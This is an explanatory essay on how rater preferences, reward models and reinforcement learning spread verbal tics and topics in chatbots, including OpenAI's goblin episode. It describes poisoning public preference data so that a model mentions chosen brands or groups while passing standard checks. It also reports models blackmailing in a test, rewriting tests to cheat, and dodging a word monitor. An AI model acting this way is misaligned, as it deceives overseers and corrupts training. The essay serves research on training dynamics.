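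Even a majority of the votes doesn't guarantee a higher average score. Suppose the answer with the lighthouse wins 57% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, where the mention is absurd. It wins nearly 52% of the votes overall. But its average lead is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.57}{0.43}+0.1\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx-0.04,$$

so gentle training would make lighthouses slightly rarer. Shapira and colleagues also show that strong training can do the opposite of gentle training. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the very highest scores, so a few outstanding answers that happen to mention a lighthouse can raise the mention rate even if such answers score worse on average.

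Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect, using agreement with the user in place of a topic. They took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the answers with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then used *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, the picked answers agreed more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the claim that the gap in scores predicts which way a model will drift, though it doesn't test the sizes in the table.

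### Words that raters prefer

The 52.4% figure comes from an experiment on word choice. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters' preferences could explain why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They suspected that raters prefer such words, but so slightly that the link between human feedback and the overuse had been hard to see.

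To find candidate words, they compared two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, the second of which had gone through fine-tuning and DPO. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had each version continue from the first half. Base used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and Instruct used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rate rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human writers did in the real second halves.

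The largest percentages are unreliable because many words in the list have the same Base rate of 0.6 per million, which probably means that Base used each of them once. The list also contains "radar", up by 2,590%, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on the subject where Base went off topic. That rise doesn't meet the definition of topical emphasis, since the prompt gave a reason for the word.

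For the second part, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of these words they contained. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new versions of each. They discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained "delve" or another notorious word, and scored the rest by adding up how much the use of each word had risen between Base and Instruct. Then they chose the 30 abstracts with the largest score gap between their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions.

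They recruited 400 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. Each participant rated 20 of the pairs, with some checks mixed in. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. In 52.4% of them, participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words. If people had no preference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a standard test.

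That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from a few hundred people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that accounts for differences between people and between abstracts. It gave the same 52.4%, but they compared this with zero instead of with 50%, the figure for no preference. The result is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

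Another weakness is that Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing the attention checks. This is normal for online studies, but it matters here because one of their explanations is that hurried raters skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the checks may have removed the people who behaved most like real raters.

The preference may also be too small to explain how much more common the words became. The two abstracts in a pair differed in many words, so no single word accounted for the whole lead of 0.096. If ten words contributed equally, each would become 10% more common at $\beta=0.1$ and about 60% more common at $\beta=0.02$. "Nuanced" became 84 times as common, which would require a $\beta$ of about 0.02 even if that word accounted for the whole lead.

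Participants seem to have disliked the word "nuanced". They chose the high-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it did not contain the word, but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Training on these votes should have made "nuanced" rarer. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after the experiment and would want more data before relying on it.

The ratings showed the same pattern for "delve" in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* In that study, 201 participants in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten with and without overused words. Across 607 ratings, they slightly preferred the versions without those words, but the difference was not significant. When an abstract opened with "delve", they chose the alternative about 58% of the time, which was significant. In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the versions with the overused words, but the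 difference was well within chance.

Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may have made some abstracts worse. The participants had also probably heard jokes about "delve", which the raters of early chatbots had not, so the experiment can't recreate how those raters felt about the word. The earlier study cast doubt on the popular theory that "delve" comes from raters who speak Nigerian English, because the overused words weren't especially common in any variety of English that Juzek and Ward checked.

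### Ratings or examples?

A more basic problem is that Llama Instruct differs from Base in its fine-tuning examples and safety training as well as in DPO, so comparing the two models can't by itself show which of these introduced the words. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most plausible cause because they knew of no evidence that the other steps produce overused words.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 one-word questions to models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training, and checked how often each version gave the answer most common among 105 other models. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, this share rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also caused the largest increase in the other models. Part of that increase comes from the base model learning to answer questions. In more than half of the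 categories, the base models already ranked the popular answer first among the likely ones, so fine-tuning made the models give favourites they had acquired in pretraining more often.

In one case, preference training made a model choose a favourite word less often. The researchers asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" about 200 times at each training stage. The base model never chose "serendipity". The fine-tuned model did, although the word is rare in the data used for training after the base stage. The word then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

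*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that human feedback is probably the decisive cause of chatbots' well-known "not X but Y" habit, by analogy with the work on "delve", but acknowledges that this is an inference. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin version of the construction in twelve open checkpoints, some of them base models and others fine-tuned or trained with DPO. Ten used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. So fine-tuning and DPO don't automatically produce the habit. The cause must be something that distinguishes the commercial models, which could equally be their raters, their examples, their size or their reinforcement learning.

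Other languages provide a weak clue. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared a model's continuations with human news writing. In English, "emphasize" occurred 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the model's, more than 300 times as many. The model overused a verb with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that this would be expected if the model picked up the preference in later training, where most of the data is in English, and carried it over into other languages. But fine-tuning examples and ratings are both mostly in English, so the pattern doesn't show which of them the preference came from.

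Ratings probably contribute to some overused words, but the evidence that they are the main cause is thin. Evidence from the pipelines that outsiders can inspect stage by stage points more to the fine-tuning examples. All of these studies are about words and phrases. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment to Juzek and Ward's on topics, using pairs of answers that are identical except that one mentions a topic such as the sea.

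### Topics that come with better answers

Raters' votes can spread a topic even if the raters have no preference for it. A vote records which answer the rater preferred but not the reason, so anything that tends to appear in better answers can get credit for their quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" while its worse ones did not. A stronger model then judged the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a survey of human raters gave similar results.

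About a fifth of the answers contained "AI" before preference training, and nearly all of them did afterwards. This happened even though the judge chose the answer without "AI" almost 80% of the time when it compared answers with similar content. Hahm and colleagues saw mentions of brands such as Nike and Tesla increase in the same way. The increase disappeared when they removed the difference in quality between answers with and without the word.

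In the earlier formula, $b$ is the whole difference in average score between answers that mention the topic and answers that don't, whatever the reason for it. If a chatbot's most vivid answers are often set by the sea, raters who enjoy vivid writing will favor answers that mention lighthouses, even if they have no opinion about lighthouses. A reward meant to encourage one quality can also encourage the chatbot to bring up a particular subject, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

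Hahm and colleagues created the link between word and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. Weak links surely do, and they are hard to remove. When the researchers repeatedly collected new votes and retrained the reward model, the word eventually spread more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly.

Length is the best-documented example of a feature that human ratings increase. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites figures showing that raters choose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. In the lighthouse table, a 60% preference raised a feature from 1% to 37% of answers at $\beta=0.1$. Longer answers have room for more subjects, so a preference for length could by itself make a chatbot mention many topics more often.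 Anyone comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore check whether its answers have become longer.

A reward model may also exaggerate the raters' preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and similar automatic judges on pairs of answers that isolated one superficial feature at a time. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The researchers conclude that standard training magnifies small quirks in the data. If so, the table above could understate the effect of a slight preference.

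### What companies tell their raters

A company can also tell its raters what to prefer. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on xAI's internal documents for its "AI tutors", who judge and correct Grok's answers. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the documents told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The documents also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

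Most of these rules concern the position Grok takes. A rater's choice between two answers to a question about feminism can change that position, but not how often Grok raises the subject, because both answers already discuss it. Grok would raise feminism more or less often only if raters also rewarded or penalised answers that brought it up when the user had not.

*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* summarises the documents as advising raters to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. "Avoid" could mean that Grok shouldn't express racism or that it shouldn't raise racism as a subject. If raters took it the second way, Grok would become less likely to mention racism even where a fair answer would, and users wouldn't see an odd reply to complain about.

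A small share of raters can affect the result. Suppose one rater in twenty always picks the answer that follows a rule about a subject, and the other nineteen have no preference. The favoured answer then wins 52.5% of the votes, almost exactly the split in Juzek and Ward's experiment. A developer would need each rater's individual record to tell whether everyone slightly preferred that answer or a few people strictly followed an instruction.

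The documents show what xAI asked of its raters, but not what the raters did or how much their work affected Grok. The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok with questions from an ideology survey. FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. xAI had also been changing the system prompt in those months, so the shifts are weak evidence of the raters' influence. They do suggest that the company could not move all of Grok's opinions in the direction it wanted.

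Other companies also give raters instructions. Snoswell explains that developers write detailed manuals of preferred positions, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to evaluate answers. The companies mostly publish descriptions of the intended result. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how ChatGPT should behave, includes the instruction to "assume an objective point of view". An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to it in a statement to Fox News reporter Miller and said that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any detectable political bias. A chatbot could score well on that measure while bringing up politics in every conversation, as long as it did so even-handedly.

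Written principles matter more directly when a model does the rating. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, an AI compares answers according to a list of principles. Shapira and colleagues see such methods as a way to avoid inheriting the biases of human raters. Outsiders can read and dispute a published principle, which they can't do with a slight, unwritten preference for certain words.

But an AI grader has its own biases, and a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify whether an unrequested remark about lighthouses is helpful. The 39.4% disagreement with human majorities came partly from such automatic judges. A developer can test whether a grader favours a subject by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in that subject and counting its choices, as Hahm and colleagues did for the word "AI". A grader costs much less per comparison than a person, so a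 developer can easily collect the thousands of judgements needed to detect a preference as slight as 52.4%.

### Planted votes

Many developers train on public preference data, and anyone who can add to that data can supply pairs with the preferred answer already marked. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how far such pairs could push a model toward a subject. They tried to make a model mention each of six subjects (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) favourably and, in a separate run, unfavourably. They did this with two public datasets, for a total of 24 cases. One dataset has about 349,000 pairs based on votes for answers on Reddit, and the other, HH-RLHF, has about 44,000 pairs of chatbot answers.

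The pairs they added amounted to 1% of the Reddit data and 4.6% of HH-RLHF. In at least half of them, the preferred answer mentioned the name in the desired tone, and the other was one that the original raters had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone. The preferred answers also went into the fine-tuning examples, as they would at a company that used the same public dataset for both purposes. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the votes and the examples.

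The model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, then went through three rounds of best-of-N training. In each round, it generated 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. They counted a case as successful if the share of these top-scoring answers with the desired mention kept rising and reached at least 10%.

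They succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases. With a favourable tone, at least 95% of the picked answers mentioned the name in all six cases on HH-RLHF and in four of the six on the Reddit data. The prompts were ordinary test questions from the two datasets, so this is emphasis in the full sense. The researchers describe the result as sometimes "over-aggressive". On ordinary pairs, the altered reward models agreed with the original raters about 72% of the time, the same as before, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the alteration.

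A short calculation shows why three rounds can be enough. If a share $p$ of the model's answers mentions the name, and the reward model picks a mention whenever there is one, then after one round of 32 answers the share is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A rate of 1% would rise to 27.5% after one round and nearly 100% after two. Even a rate of 0.1% would rise to 3%, then 64%, then nearly 100%. Actual rates are lower when the reward model sometimes prefers another answer or when the model doesn't fully learn from the chosen answers.

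The worst reported failures were all attempts to produce negative mentions. In five of them, no more than 3% of the picked answers had the desired mention after three rounds. On HH-RLHF, the reward model seems to be part of the reason. A reward model trained without the added pairs scored a negative mention above the original preferred answer only 14% of the time, compared with 31% for a positive mention. Perhaps raters looking for a helpful assistant disliked unprompted criticism. Adding the pairs raised these figures to 95% for positive mentions but only 80% for negative ones. With one exception, Baumgärtner and colleagues' attempts failed whenever this figure was below 82.8%.

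The clean reward model for the Reddit data showed no such bias, yet three of the five failures happened with that data. Part of the explanation may be how often the model already wrote the desired mention after fine-tuning. The attack succeeded wherever the mention appeared in more than 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers. If a model almost never criticises Shell, the reward model has few critical answers to favour.

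The researchers tested how much depended on the reward model by having a clean one choose among the altered chatbots' answers. After fine-tuning and the first round, it picked few answers that mentioned the name, although the chatbots were writing them and the altered reward model preferred them. It picked them regularly only once most of the available answers contained the name. The researchers therefore suggest that developers take the data for the reward model from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning examples. However, they didn't train a chatbot on the clean model's choices, so it isn't certain that this would have ended the habit.

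This protection also depends on the quality of the planted answers. A language model wrote them, while ordinary users wrote the original answers in the Reddit data. The clean reward model for that data already scored the planted answers above the preferred original answers in more than 60% of comparisons. Hahm and colleagues had the same problem with reward models that were not trained on their data. Those models scored answers lower for containing the word "AI" when the rest of the answer was similar, but they still picked more and more answers containing it as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better.

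## How a habit rewarded in one setting spreads: OpenAI's goblins

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked a word to better answers, and OpenAI did something similar by accident. Several of its models began comparing bugs, spreadsheets and file formats to goblins. In *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the company traced the habit to a reward for one style of answer. The models also mentioned goblins in answers to which that reward never applied.

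### From the first count to the Nerdy personality

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for the check to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

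The count seems to have covered all of ChatGPT's answers, including those to people who asked for a goblin in a game or a bedtime story. Including requested goblins makes a change in the model look smaller than it is. If half of the earlier goblins were requested (an invented share) and requests stayed level, unrequested goblins rose from 0.5 to 2.25 times the old total, a 4.5-fold increase, while the total rose only 2.75-fold.

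The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that creature words were especially common in chats with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Selecting it added a system prompt with instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention any creatures.

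Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The other 97.5% of responses shared the remaining 33.3%, so the average Nerdy response contained

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx78$$

times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a general fashion for the word on the internet would have spread more evenly, which seems right. But a ratio of 78 could still have come from the prompt's request for playfulness, from training under that prompt, or from the users themselves, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot probably ask about fantasy games more often than others do. Sending the same questions with and without the prompt would remove the differences between users. It wouldn't separate the prompt from the training.

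OpenAI didn't publish the share of responses that contained a goblin. The lift of 2.75 can't be used in its place, but the ratio of 78 puts some limits on it. This table shows what that ratio implies for three possible rates under Nerdy, assuming no answer contains more than one goblin.

| Nerdy answers with a goblin | Other answers with a goblin | All answers with a goblin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
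| 10% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 0.013% | 0.038% |

Even if every Nerdy answer had mentioned a goblin, only about one in 78 other answers would have. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* describes the habit as appearing in "almost every user conversation", which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless most conversations were extremely long.

### The reward audit

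OpenAI suspected that its training for the personalities was making mentions of goblins more common. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave rollouts with either word a higher average score in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

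The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which there was any bonus, not the size of the bonus. If mentioning goblins had made no difference to the reward, the share should have been near 50%. OpenAI described the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but gave neither their size nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with a bonus in 16 of them, and tossing 21 coins gives at least 16 heads about once in 75 tries. With more datasets, a share this high would be even less likely to arise by chance. However, OpenAI picked out this reward after comparing it with others, and datasets with similar tasks don't count as independent tests.

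The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or other features of the answers containing it. Those answers are presumably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. One could check by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again. A drop in scores would mean that the reward favoured the word itself. If the scores didn't drop, "goblin" was being rewarded because it appeared alongside other features that scored well, like the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Training would spread the word in either case, but in the second case another reward for playful writing could easily bring it back.

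### Shared weights

The audit explains why goblin mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only with that prompt, yet mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviours grow in reinforcement learning. It applies to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and learns from how far each scores above or below the group's average. In its standard form the equation is

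$$\frac{dp}{dt}=k\,p\,\bar A,$$

where $p$ is the share of answers with the behaviour, $\bar A$ is their average advantage over the group, measured in units of the group's spread of scores $\sigma$, and $k$ is a constant of the training recipe. If a goblin adds $u$ points to an answer, then $\bar A=(1-p)u/\sigma$, because the goblins raise the group's average as well. A line of algebra gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{ku}{\sigma}.$$

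So the logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate while $u$ and $\sigma$ stay the same. Going from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 takes about as much training as going from one in 100 to one in two. A developer who tracks only the share of answers containing a goblin will see almost no change during the first half of that training, which fits OpenAI's description of a habit that "crept in subtly".

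The Beam researchers fitted the constant on one training run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Because the researchers predicted rewards rather than words, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses GRPO, this result supports the general form of the calculation but not any particular figure for goblins.

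The same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose that training under the prompt adds some amount to the log-odds of "goblin", and that the adjusted weights add the same amount when the prompt is absent. While goblin mentions are rare, their rate then grows by the same factor with and without the prompt, which is the pattern OpenAI saw. For example, if the rate rose from 0.1% to 1% in Nerdy answers, it might rise from 0.001% to 0.01% in ordinary ones.

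If the two rates rose in proportion, that stretch of training did not create the ratio of 78 between them. The gap must then come from earlier training, from what the prompt asks for, or from the questions Nerdy users ask. OpenAI found the reward because goblins were concentrated under Nerdy, but that concentration is a poor measure of the reward's effect.

A model could in principle learn to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt. Sun and colleagues' models learned nearly the same kind of restriction for the words planted in poems, but their training included ordinary examples that showed where the words didn't belong. If mentioning goblins neither gains nor loses points outside the Nerdy condition, reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to avoid them there. Only a penalty for straying from the reference model, if the developer uses one, pushes the rate back down.

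The evidence for this mechanism is that the two rates rose in parallel during training, as OpenAI observed. This is good evidence of a general change inside the model, but another reward in the same training could also have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was responsible. OpenAI doesn't report one, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

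### Rollouts that become fine-tuning examples

A model's habit of mentioning goblins can also pass to the next model through training text, because developers often save a model's rollouts and use them as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style favours some answers that mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. Some of those rollouts then go into the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

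Fine-tuning mostly copies the rates in its data, so reusing rollouts would by itself keep the goblins at their old level. For the loop to add anything, the data must contain more goblins than the model would otherwise write in the same context. This can happen if the developer keeps the highest-scoring rollouts and the score favours goblins. It can also happen if Nerdy answers lose their prompt on the way into the data. Suppose that 2.5% of the saved rollouts are Nerdy ones, that they have 78 times as many goblins as the rest, and that the developer drops the personality prompt from all of them. The next model would learn an ordinary rate of

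$$0.025\times78+0.975\times1\approx2.9$$

times the old one, with no reward for goblins at all. OpenAI hasn't said how it prepares these examples.

OpenAI's researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found other tic words: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Such examples could create a feedback loop, but the search doesn't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI hasn't said what share of the data they made up or described training the same model without them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests it inherited the habit through the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

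*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers better evidence that habits spread this way. It studied traits that a version of Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning alone, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different teacher model write the answers to small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts from the data did not. The habits evidently came from the model that had written the original answers, and the other examples still carried enough of the signal to pass them on.

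### Goblins before GPT-5.1

Some users say they noticed goblins by April 2025, long before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI concedes that the habit "may have started earlier" than its first count. These sightings rule out an online theory that the models first picked up the word from Simon Willison's post calling GPT-5 a "research goblin", because he published it months later.

They don't count against OpenAI's explanation in the same way. A reward can only reinforce goblin mentions if the model already produces some. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses "rich-get-richer" to describe the general pattern in which behaviours that are already common when reinforcement learning starts have an advantage over rarer ones. Programmers have long blamed gremlins for faults in machines, which may help explain why the model already mentioned similar creatures such as goblins.

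The early reports show that OpenAI has explained why the habit grew but not where it began. They also make the company's choice of GPT-5.1 as a starting point look a little arbitrary. Without counts from earlier models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the habit was already growing before the Nerdy reward.

### The fixes, and what happened next

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins should then have dropped by about two thirds, if its users switched to other personalities and everything else stayed the same. OpenAI recorded a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tried that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once.

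OpenAI therefore instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (TidBITS, 2026) quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. Users found it after OpenAI put the text on GitHub, and the company published its explanation within days. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. It meant this more or less as a joke, but the command makes a clean experiment possible. Anyone could give Codex the same few thousand tasks with and without the ban and count the mentions of creatures to find the absolute rate, which OpenAI left out.

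The instruction did not remove the habit from the model's weights. On 5 May a writer for TidBITS was using ChatGPT to work on a presentation when it started producing lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin". It called converting a PowerPoint file "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The article lists eight of these lines, all from one long conversation, and at least one refers back to an earlier goblin. Once the word is in the conversation, the model is more likely to use it again, so eight goblins in one chat are much weaker evidence of a high rate than one goblin in each of eight chats. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions another user who still saw goblins and gremlins after an update meant to curb them. These reports show that goblins still appeared in GPT-5.5's time, but not how common they were.

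Some commenters called OpenAI's fix superficial, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the case as a sign of a deeper problem in how companies train models. The criticism fits the Codex instruction but is unfair to the fix as a whole, because OpenAI also removed the reward that it believed was responsible. The criticism is stronger against the word filter, because Engels and Nanda's results suggest that examples written by a model with the goblin habit might pass it on even if they never mention goblins. But a word is much easier to detect than a readiness to blackmail, so a filter should work better here than it did in their experiments.

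Another weakness of filters and penalties is that a model can switch to variants of a behaviour that they don't catch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a very small model that earned one point for each simple question it answered. On questions about colour, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earned an extra tenth of a point. A monitor could detect all of them except "indeed". Without any intervention, the model often wrote both "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers penalised the words the monitor caught, the model switched to "indeed" every time. Similarly, a developer who penalised mentions of goblins and gremlins but kept rewarding whimsical metaphors could expect the model to mention other creatures instead, such as imps. OpenAI avoided the most obvious version of this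 by removing the reward, but any other reward for playful writing could bring the problem back with a creature that isn't on the list.

The proper test of the fixes is a model that began training after them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a creature count for any GPT-6 model, or a later one for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, it trained those two smaller models with methods similar to those for GPT-6 Astra, so the count for any one of the three would probably be close to the counts for the others. The lack of a second goblin controversy is mildly encouraging, but the rate may only have fallen below what people notice, or a system prompt may be suppressing it.

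### Why goblins spread when intended traits often do not

Nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins outside the Nerdy personality, but they spread anyway. Developers often struggle to spread the traits they do want. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. It's strange that one reward for nerdiness can put goblins into answers about spreadsheets, while deliberate training in honesty or restraint has trouble carrying over to new contexts.

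Tics probably seem to spread more easily than virtues partly because people judge them by different standards. Suppose that training adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour in a new context, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If goblins appeared in 0.01% of answers before, they now appear in 0.074%, and the developer investigates the 640% rise. If a model did the right thing in 5% of hard cases before, it now does so in 28%, and the developer concludes that the training failed to generalise. Yet the two traits have spread equally well. The developer treats them differently because even an occasional tic is a nuisance, while a virtue is expected nearly every time. The goblins didn't generalise by that stricter standard either, since two thirds of them appeared in just 2.5% of the answers.

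The goblin case also involves a selection effect. Companies accidentally train many small habits into chatbots, but they would never write a blog post about one that stayed in the setting where it was rewarded. That means we can't use this case to estimate how often accidental habits spread.

Real differences in the training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One worrying example is a model that simply seeks reward, and an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggested the same. The idea applies to goblins too. OpenAI's audit found the bonus in most of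 the datasets, so adding a goblin raised the score on many kinds of task, and a metaphor fits into almost any answer. If a developer instead trains restraint on a single type of dilemma, the model may score just as well by learning only how to answer that type.

Results on intended traits fit this reasonably well. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on advice about users' own dilemmas carried over better than training on near-copies of the test. OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits, in fields such as health, science and education. It reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in domains the training didn't cover. So intended traits can spread, and Lindsey's remark describes a common outcome but doesn't always hold.

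A second difference is how other parts of training reward the trait. Mentioning a goblin in a coding answer doesn't affect the reward if it depends on whether the code passes its tests, but admitting that the code doesn't work may lower the reward a good deal. Character training therefore has to overcome rewards elsewhere in the pipeline that favour the opposite behaviour, while the goblins faced no such opposing rewards. In the growth equation, $u$ for goblins was positive under Nerdy and about zero everywhere else, while for honesty it can be positive in one environment and negative in another. The framework was made to measure pressures like these, but nobody seems to have used it to compare a verbal tic with a character trait.

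Perhaps the two kinds of trait also end up in different places in the network. Ward and colleagues can partly control where a trait ends up by adding two small sets of new neurons to each layer of a model. When a monitor flags a rollout for unwanted behaviour, only the second set learns from it, and the researchers delete that set after training. They tried this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles where the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Before the deletion, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. When both sets learned from every rollout and the researchers then deleted the second, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

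That comparison supports the shared-weights explanation of the goblins. Unless something restricts it, training stores a habit in whatever weights are available, including ones the model needs for everything else. This explanation does little to solve the puzzle, because ordinary character training also adjusts all the weights, so its effects should spread for the same reason. Variety and the lack of opposing rewards seem likelier causes, along with the different standards people apply.

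An experiment could test, at modest cost, whether the goblins spread because they were rewarded across a variety of tasks or because nothing discouraged them elsewhere. A researcher would reward a model for using a harmless word under one personality prompt, with one kind of task in some runs and twenty in others. In half the runs of each type, the model would also receive a small penalty for using the word whenever that prompt was absent. If variety caused the spread, the word should appear without the prompt mainly in the runs with twenty kinds of task. If the lack of a penalty caused it, adding one should confine the word to the prompt regardless of the number of tasks.

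## Subjects that models return to without being told to

The TidBITS writer saw all eight goblins in one long chat, where each goblin made the next more likely. Some subjects depend almost entirely on this build-up. A model may rarely raise them in a first answer but still reach them in a long enough conversation.

An *attractor* is a subject or manner toward which long, open-ended conversations drift from many different starting points. To see how it differs from a high mention rate, suppose that at each turn a conversation is either on a subject or off it. If it is off, it has a chance $a$ of moving onto the subject at the next turn, and if it is on, a chance $b$ of leaving. The share of conversations that are on the subject after $n$ turns, when all of them start off it, is

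$$P_n=\frac{a}{a+b}\big(1-(1-a-b)^n\big).$$

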